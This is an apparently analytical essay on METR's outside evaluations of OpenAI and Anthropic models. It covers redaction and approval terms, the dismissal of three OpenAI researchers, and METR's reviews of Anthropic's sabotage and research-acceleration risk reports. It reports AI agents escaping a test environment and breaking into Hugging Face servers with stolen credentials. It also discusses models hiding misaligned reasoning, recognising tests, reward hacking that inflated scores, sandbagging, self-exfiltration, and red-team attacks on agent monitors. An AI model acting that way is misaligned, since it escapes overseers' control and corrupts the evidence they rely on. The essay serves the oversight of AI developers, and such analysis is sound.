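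None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, although each could decide what non-public information about itself METR could include. METR sent them a draft one week before the planned publication date and told them it was giving notice, not asking for approval. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. METR considered this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, which required it to submit certain reports for approval.

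METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. A company could leave silently at any point before it approved non-public information for the report. Readers therefore cannot know whether any company besides the four that finished began the pilot and withdrew, perhaps after METR found something embarrassing. The option to leave may also have given the four more leverage, because METR could lose a participant by pressing too hard.

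Companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without notice to readers. That rule is reasonable for readers who want to know only whether METR's main conclusion holds, but less helpful for those with other questions, such as how well one of the companies monitors its agents.

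METR also said that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected its judgement about which redactions to contest. It said it sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment, and that it tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies.

Leaving out a weak and irrelevant claim is normal editing. But METR might have demanded stronger evidence for criticism than for praise, which would make the report as a whole somewhat too favorable even if every sentence in it were true. METR stood by its claims and conclusions, but wrote that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

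### METR's current terms

Approval rights continued after the pilot. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post on GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a month after METR published the pilot. Companies and METR seem to have agreed terms separately for each project, so readers need to check each report's terms.

In October 2026, METR published an approach to transparency that addresses one of the pilot's weaknesses. METR applied it in November to its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose whether the company had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used the same terms when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In that assessment, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted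 most of the evidence METR found most informative.

That disclosure is valuable because readers might otherwise have found the redactions hard to notice. Some were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to withhold. An evaluator that has seen the full evidence can also help readers judge a company's redactions. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report for the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which includes METR's findings on the redactions in the public version.

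METR also has a conflict of interest policy, under which it aims to reduce conflicts where possible and disclose any remaining ones in its reports on companies.

| METR publication | What the company could do | What METR disclosed about the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 report, Aug 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | Three kinds of redaction, with no effect on conclusions or tone |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, Nov 2025 | OpenAI had to approve it | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
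| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Four companies could redact non-public information or leave silently, but not approve the report | No other redactions important to the conclusions, except where noted |
| GPT-5.6 Sol report, Jun 2026 | OpenAI had to approve it | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Summaries on Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, Sep to Nov 2026 | Anthropic could edit them | METR signed off on the final text |
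| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, Oct 2026 | Anthropic could redact or veto it | No redactions; minor changes; same conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed at Anthropic, Nov 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

### Whether a confidentiality review leaves independence intact

METR's notes on the OpenAI reports suggest an argument that such reviews do little harm:

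1. The company reviews the text only to remove confidential details.
2. The evaluator's conclusions can appear without those details.
3. Therefore the published conclusions are still the evaluator's own.

There is good reason to accept the conclusion for the reports that METR has published. METR's assurance is specific, and proof that it was false would badly damage METR's reputation. OpenAI had to approve the posts containing this assurance, but it also let METR tell readers that OpenAI could block conclusions. A company trying to hide its influence would probably have objected to that disclosure first.

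The argument is a less reliable guide to future reports, because its first premise depends on an informal understanding, while OpenAI has a legal right to block. This difference has no practical effect as long as the findings are tolerable to OpenAI. But if METR reached a conclusion that could seriously harm the company, OpenAI could use that right, and METR could appeal only to the informal understanding.

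The second premise fails when the conclusion itself would reveal a secret. For example, an evaluator might learn from confidential training plans that a company's next model will probably be able to automate most AI research. Publishing that forecast would reveal something about the plans, so a lawyer checking for secrets could remove it in good faith, with the same effect as a veto over the conclusion.

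A milder real example is the 20-hour limit in METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, which relied on confidential information. METR could tell readers only that OpenAI had shared something relevant. The forecast was reassuring, so OpenAI had little reason to object to it. METR would also have needed OpenAI's permission to publish an alarming forecast based on the same kind of evidence.

#### Blocked and unwritten reports

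METR's assurances also don't help readers with reports that are never published. Suppose an evaluator completes 20 confidential assessments, four of them alarming, and companies block three of those four. The public then sees 16 reassuring reports and one alarming one. The alarming share falls from 20% to about 6%, and every published report can still include a truthful statement that the company did not change its conclusions.

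There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has blocked a METR report, but this is only mildly reassuring because a confidentiality agreement could also prevent such evidence from coming out. METR can still test a model after release and publish whatever it finds using public access. It could report a high score on a software task this way, but not a dangerous incident inside the company or a plan for an unreleased model.

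An evaluator may also leave something out without the company asking it to. METR's explanation of the unflattering claims it omitted from the Frontier Risk Report shows how this can happen. A reader commented under the report, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That was probably right in early 2026, when a company could decline to take part and face little more than mild criticism. This may be changing, as Anthropic has since signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

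#### What METR gets in return

The argument for accepting these restrictions is that METR gets access it could not get otherwise. In 2025, METR evaluated several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, so neither could use an agreement with METR to block the results. But METR had no internal information about those models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it learned of misbehaviour inside OpenAI that an evaluator with only public access would probably not have discovered.

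Readers are better off with a report that the company has reviewed than with no report, but the absence of a METR report is not evidence that a model is safe. METR's published conclusions about OpenAI's models appear to be its own. But readers cannot know how representative those conclusions are until METR can always tell the public when a company has blocked a report or withdrawn from an assessment.

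### Standards for outside evaluations

An evaluator that insists on better terms alone risks losing the work to a less demanding competitor. Common standards could reduce that risk, because a company would face the same requests from every serious evaluator. METR says on its *Careers* page that it has contributed to AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations. Such a standard helps most with the problems described here if it covers the right to publish as well as how to run a good test.

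OpenAI's May 2026 playbook is mainly about running good tests. The company recommends that evaluators report:

- what claim the evaluation was meant to support
- what the tasks involved
- which model, settings, tools and safeguards they tested
- how much time, computation and money they allowed
- how they tried to get the model's best performance
- how they checked for cheating, sandbagging, refusals and other problems that could distort the result

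These recommendations are sensible, and a system card that followed them would avoid many of the omissions in OpenAI's older cards. OpenAI illustrates one recommendation with METR's evaluation of GPT-5.4. METR first estimated the model's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers excluded successes that came from reward hacking. OpenAI argues that an estimate is much more useful when readers can see which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

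OpenAI adds that evaluators should give these details subject to any security or confidentiality concerns. It does not say who decides whether a concern is valid, or who may approve, redact or block a report. An evaluator could follow every recommendation in the playbook and still need the developer's permission to publish. OpenAI could close much of this gap by also asking for a statement of what the developer had the right to remove and whether it used that right.

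The playbook also gives OpenAI some influence over methods. OpenAI asks capability evaluators to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own software for coding agents. The request is reasonable because many customers use Codex. But METR had found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max probably did much worse with Codex than with METR's usual scaffold, so a Codex baseline can understate what a model can do.

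Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra thinks nobody can develop safety standards while having to rely on opaque judgement. If so, redaction does harm even when the evaluator is completely independent, because METR could examine secret evidence honestly and still misinterpret it, and outside researchers would be unable to find the mistake.

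Some secrecy is still justified because publishing details of how a company trains its models could speed up its competitors, which most people worried about AI risk don't want. Cotra's argument is strongest for evidence that would reveal little about how to build a better model, such as how often a company's agents misbehave and how quickly its staff notice.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

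Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how a company's confidentiality rules can affect those conversations.

On October 2, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni after an internal investigation found they had mishandled sensitive information. It cited reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

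On October 9, OpenAI said publicly that its investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information the researchers had mishandled or who had received it.

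The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave how Korbak had communicated with METR as the reason for the dismissal, without further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate after a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak said "talking to METR" was part of the job. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) describes this as the researchers' general position on their outside work.

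Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In the letter, the three also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company, and said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, ABC News reported.

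The two accounts of Korbak's case are partly compatible, because Korbak's job could have included talking to METR even if Korbak told METR something that OpenAI's rules did not allow. The dispute is over whether the researchers broke those rules and, if they did, whether OpenAI fired them for it. Outsiders cannot settle either question without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep the material secret, but doing so prevents it from proving its case.

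METR published its detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before news of the dismissals, so the dismissals probably did not affect what METR learned for that report. They may matter more for later investigations. Even if OpenAI was right to fire all three, other employees now know that they could lose their jobs over a mistake in dealing with an evaluator, and some will probably volunteer less. A company could reduce this effect by giving staff written rules about what they may tell an evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, and a quick way to check when they are unsure.

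## Evaluators' reviews of developers' own risk reports

METR has published signed reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which are long arguments about how much danger Anthropic's models pose. These reviews reverse the roles in a system card, where the developer describes what the evaluator found. METR's updates page lists five such reviews, the first from October 2025 and the latest from November 2026.

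Reviewing a risk report gives the evaluator a clear place to disagree with the developer. In a system card, the evaluator usually supplies results and the developer draws the conclusion. A reviewer can also accept the developer's conclusion but reject the reasoning behind it, as METR has done. The arrangement's weakness is that Anthropic chooses what to argue and holds most of the evidence.

### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

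Anthropic wrote its first risk report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as practice for duties it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions by these models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic considered nine routes to such sabotage, which METR listed in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A model might, for example, poison the training data of its successors, copy itself out of the company's control or sandbag on safety research. Anthropic also gave three general reasons for thinking the risk low:

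1. Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one conversation to the next.

METR agreed that the risk was low. It accepted the first reason and "mostly" agreed with the other two. It found nine minor problems, three significant ones and no "critical" ones, which it defined as problems that would probably overturn the main conclusion.

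#### Whether a model can hide a goal without planning to

The main disagreement was over the second reason. Anthropic argued that a model with a secret motive would have to plan how to hide it without writing any of the plan down, and that Opus 4 was not capable enough to do this. METR replied that hiding a goal might not take any planning. Training could make a model habitually leave the goal out of its written reasoning, especially if the model had been penalised for writing down misaligned thoughts. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning.

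Anthropic's evidence for the third reason came largely from alignment tests, and the same objection weakened it. If a model can learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in writing, researchers will not see this in its chain of thought. METR thought Anthropic had been too confident in ruling this out.

METR was also unconvinced by Anthropic's evidence on reward hacking. Anthropic had trained the model against the cheating it detected, which might have taught the model to cheat less or to hide its cheating better. In Anthropic's data, mentions of cheating in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as cheating in its code, and the company took this as a sign that the model was not hiding anything. METR answered that nobody knew what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its cheating.

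One of METR's smaller objections concerned Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Anthropic had counted this as a sign that the model could not carry out complex plans, but METR thought it was barely evidence at all. METR also complained that Anthropic had not explained how difficult it would be to sabotage safety research or poison training data, so readers could not tell whether a weak model might do either.

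METR still thought hidden misalignment was unlikely, because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. Its agreement therefore depended heavily on those limits, and this reason for confidence weakens with each more capable release.

#### What Anthropic changed

The most useful correction came after METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist of assurances, much like the one OpenAI completed for GPT-5. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

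Nothing suggests that the first answer was dishonest, but a company can evidently be mistaken about how it trained its own model. That is a reason for caution about OpenAI's assurances on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR largely had to accept without verification.

METR tried to test Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. METR had completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is weak evidence, but the method is good and other evaluators could copy it. Anthropic also let METR speak to Apollo about the early Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying.

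METR also reviewed Anthropic's redactions, which were fairly small and individually marked, and thought they struck a reasonable balance between commercial secrecy and openness. According to METR, the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned differences in capability between models. METR asked for a public summary of what Anthropic had withheld about these differences, and Anthropic added one.

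An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor problems and six significant ones. Anthropic addressed many of them by the final version, but readers cannot see what most of those were. METR also said at the time that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review.

### The paired reviews of March and May 2026

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. One covers the text METR received on February 11, and the other covers a revised text Anthropic sent on March 3. METR expected the public version to change to resemble the revised text. Readers needed the first review to know how strong the original case was, and they needed the second because the first includes complaints about passages that would no longer be in the updated report.

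METR recommends the first review because it gives METR's judgement of the report as originally received. Both reviews have an appendix on the differences between them, so a reader can work out what improved after an outsider objected. Readers of a system card can't do this because they see only the agreed text.

The second review still calls for some caution because METR wrote it before Anthropic published the changes. METR promised another update if the public version differed in ways that materially affected its opinions.

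#### Opus 4.6

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but it thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that evaluation awareness might have made Anthropic's alignment assessment less sensitive. METR knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more of the same kind. Apollo had declined to assess this model formally a few weeks earlier for much the same reason.

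METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. It was sensible for METR to consider this, but Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. METR's agreement in March therefore supports the claim that the model was safe more strongly than the claim that Anthropic had shown this before release.

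#### The February report on automated research

METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion".

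Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. To illustrate the problem with sample size, suppose none of 20 randomly chosen employees thinks the model could replace a researcher. As many as 14% of all staff might still think it could (the upper limit at 95% confidence). METR's earlier research had also found that people are badly calibrated when they answer questions like these, which a larger sample would not fix.

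Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The mistake matters more because the survey was small and the miscount favoured the company's conclusion.

METR's other main objection was to Anthropic's reasoning, which focused on whether a model could fully automate research. METR argued that AI could greatly speed up research well before that point, and that this might also be dangerous. It recommended that Anthropic also report evidence that would give earlier warning of progress.

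Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original report to rely on. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

The February section had no redactions for METR to comment on, but according to METR, Anthropic relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests of research ability, and gave only summaries of it. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the rest out. Unlike a redaction, evidence that a company never put in the document leaves no gap for readers to notice.

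### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next risk report, which is 186 pages long, on August 14, 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published the next day, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and kept its rating for the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence.

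Mowshowitz pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, could request an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so. METR reviewed two sections in the autumn.

#### Misalignment

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to Anthropic is very unlikely. Anthropic also lists several ways it might be wrong. For example, its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes, or they might recognise tests more often. METR had raised both possibilities in its earlier reviews.

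Jurkovic and colleagues based their October review of this section entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described their work as relatively lightweight. A review like this can find gaps in an argument or conclusions that go beyond the stated evidence, but it can do little to establish that the evidence is correct. Anthropic's comments also led METR to improve part of its own method.

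#### Automated research

METR published its review of the automated research section on November 5. It had far better access for this review, with both the private version of the report and extensive internal data. The review was part of a larger study of Anthropic's research.

Anthropic had by then updated its threshold for automated AI research, and in the August report it used leading indicators to assess acceleration directly. METR had asked for both changes in May, though Anthropic may have had other reasons for making them.

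Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed. It also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code the company added to its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's policy uses it as a threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects a year of progress equal to two years at the baseline pace. Anthropic judges the baseline both by the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and by the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

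In the private version, Anthropic was less sure that it was below the threshold of a twofold acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just under two, and that it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

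METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR had the better argument, although Anthropic's wording was defensible in a narrow sense, since 1.97 is below two and the company suspected that its estimate was too high. A reader who sees "less than two" cannot tell 1.2 from 1.97, and the difference matters because the threshold is exactly two. Anthropic had also told METR in the private version that it might already be over the threshold, which readers could not have inferred from the public wording.

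METR and Anthropic disagreed less about whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold than about the wording. METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed it by July 15, the last date the report covered, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. METR also agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

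### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

Alongside the review, METR published a separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, for which it investigated the question itself rather than judging a developer's argument. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team studied benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and staff surveys. It did not ask to try the unreleased models.

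Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's index of benchmark scores. The table uses figures from Brinsa and Lorica to show how much the estimate depends on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
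|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | About 1.9 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, with other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from other companies | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include. METR also thought most of the alternative assumptions in the second row fitted the data about equally well. A measurement this imprecise can't show whether a company is just above or just below two.

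Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. The data on newer, unreleased models, however, make a lasting change of pace more likely. Outsiders could not see these models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when the first Mythos model appeared, followed by progress at the old pace. Anthropic had treated Mythos Preview as a jump of this kind in its June card for Mythos 5.

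#### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's employees disagreed among themselves, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

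In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a much larger speedup than the company's results suggested. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. They also measure something different, because a speedup in people's own work can be much larger than the speedup in a whole project. For example, if half of a project's time goes to writing code and half to waiting for a model to train, writing the code 12 times faster would make the whole project only about 1.8 times faster.

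AI may also improve research in ways that comparing working times doesn't measure. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now try far more ideas. More experiments should help, but some will be ones that people were right to skip.

#### The redactions

Anthropic redacted most of METR's most informative evidence, saying it did so to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

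This uncertainty makes the redactions a more serious problem, because other researchers might well have reached a different estimate from the same evidence. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, McCandlish defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. That defence is weakest for an overall rate of progress, because a competitor would learn little from it about how to match it. McCandlish also reported reaching many of the same conclusions as METR. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but still thought the report worth having.

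### Anthropic's statement of November 10

Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned sale of shares to the public that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. Zinner traced how the filing's wording had changed over two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had determined that the threshold was met "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

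Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, it had said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The card and the filing are compatible because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

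METR found it plausible, on evidence of what had already happened, that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Anthropic based its November decision on a forecast. Its policy deliberately allows this, since a benchmark trend shows an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over. The filing is therefore not an admission that METR had been right about August, as a company could expect a doubling next year without having achieved one in July.

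METR's work may have influenced the decision, since Anthropic must have seen the assessment before November 5 to redact it. But Anthropic had already warned on November 2 that it might be about to meet the threshold, and it had plenty of internal data, so the timing does not show that METR changed Anthropic's mind.

METR researcher Ajeya Cotra went further than the review. Mowshowitz quotes Cotra's opinion that, judging from METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra was writing in November, so this need not conflict with the view of colleagues who doubted that Anthropic had crossed it by mid-July.

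The November decision is even harder for readers to check than the August one. It depends on forecasts for future models, which METR listed among the evidence it could not share because of Anthropic's redactions. In the filing, Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. It could have given a rough range without revealing how it trains its models.

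Under its policy, Anthropic plans to respond to meeting the threshold by recording critical AI development work and using AI to look for threats from insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans to do ambitious security research, assess alignment systematically, and describe its progress in risk reports that outsiders will review. The policy includes tougher recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On November 10, it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

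### The September card and the November assessment

In September, Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5.1 card that METR's findings were consistent with its view that the risk was low and that the model's effect on research was in line with current trends. Two months later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR was answering different questions each time, so the later finding is not necessarily a reversal. The September details below are from METR's summary in the card.

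| | Summary in the September card | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Could Mythos 5.1 fully automate or drastically speed up AI research? | How much faster is Anthropic improving its models, and how much of this is due to AI? |
| Main evidence | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and a few tests | Internal data on released and unreleased models, and about 15 interviews |
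| Time | 10 business days of access to the model | 11 weeks |
| Answer | Probably not, with some uncertainty | About twice as fast, probably mostly because of AI |

Both answers can be correct. Anthropic's pace could double even if Mythos 5.1 had a modest effect, because it also depends on the other models its staff use, including unreleased ones, and on hiring and other changes. Even a model "in line with current trends" is evidence of rapid acceleration if the trend has become twice as steep.

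The November findings show how little information the September sentence gave readers, though the findings do not make it false. METR was almost three weeks into the larger study when Anthropic published the card. Adding that METR had not estimated the overall speed-up, and that a fuller assessment was under way, would have kept readers from taking METR's agreement as an answer to the larger question.

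### METR's work on OpenAI's methods

METR has published less of this kind about OpenAI. Its list of updates, which is incomplete, contains no review of an OpenAI risk report. The nearest equivalent is METR's summary of its methodology review for gpt-oss, published on October 23, 2025. In it, METR described its recommendations for OpenAI's experiments under the Preparedness Framework and how OpenAI followed up on them. The gpt-oss models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. OpenAI cannot recall the copies if someone later finds a dangerous use, so a mistake in its safety experiments would be especially hard to correct.

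The advantage of a methodology review over a review of a finished report is that the developer can get advice early enough to run a better experiment. But a methodology review is narrower, because an evaluator can approve of how a company designed its tests without agreeing that the results show the model is safe.

METR has also tested safeguards at both companies. In March 2026, it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents. In October, it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies. Anthropic's published August argument that harm from misaligned models is unlikely relies partly on monitoring, so readers can compare the findings at Anthropic with that argument. METR lists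 no review of a comparable argument from OpenAI, which makes it harder to judge how much the vulnerabilities there should change estimates of the overall risk.
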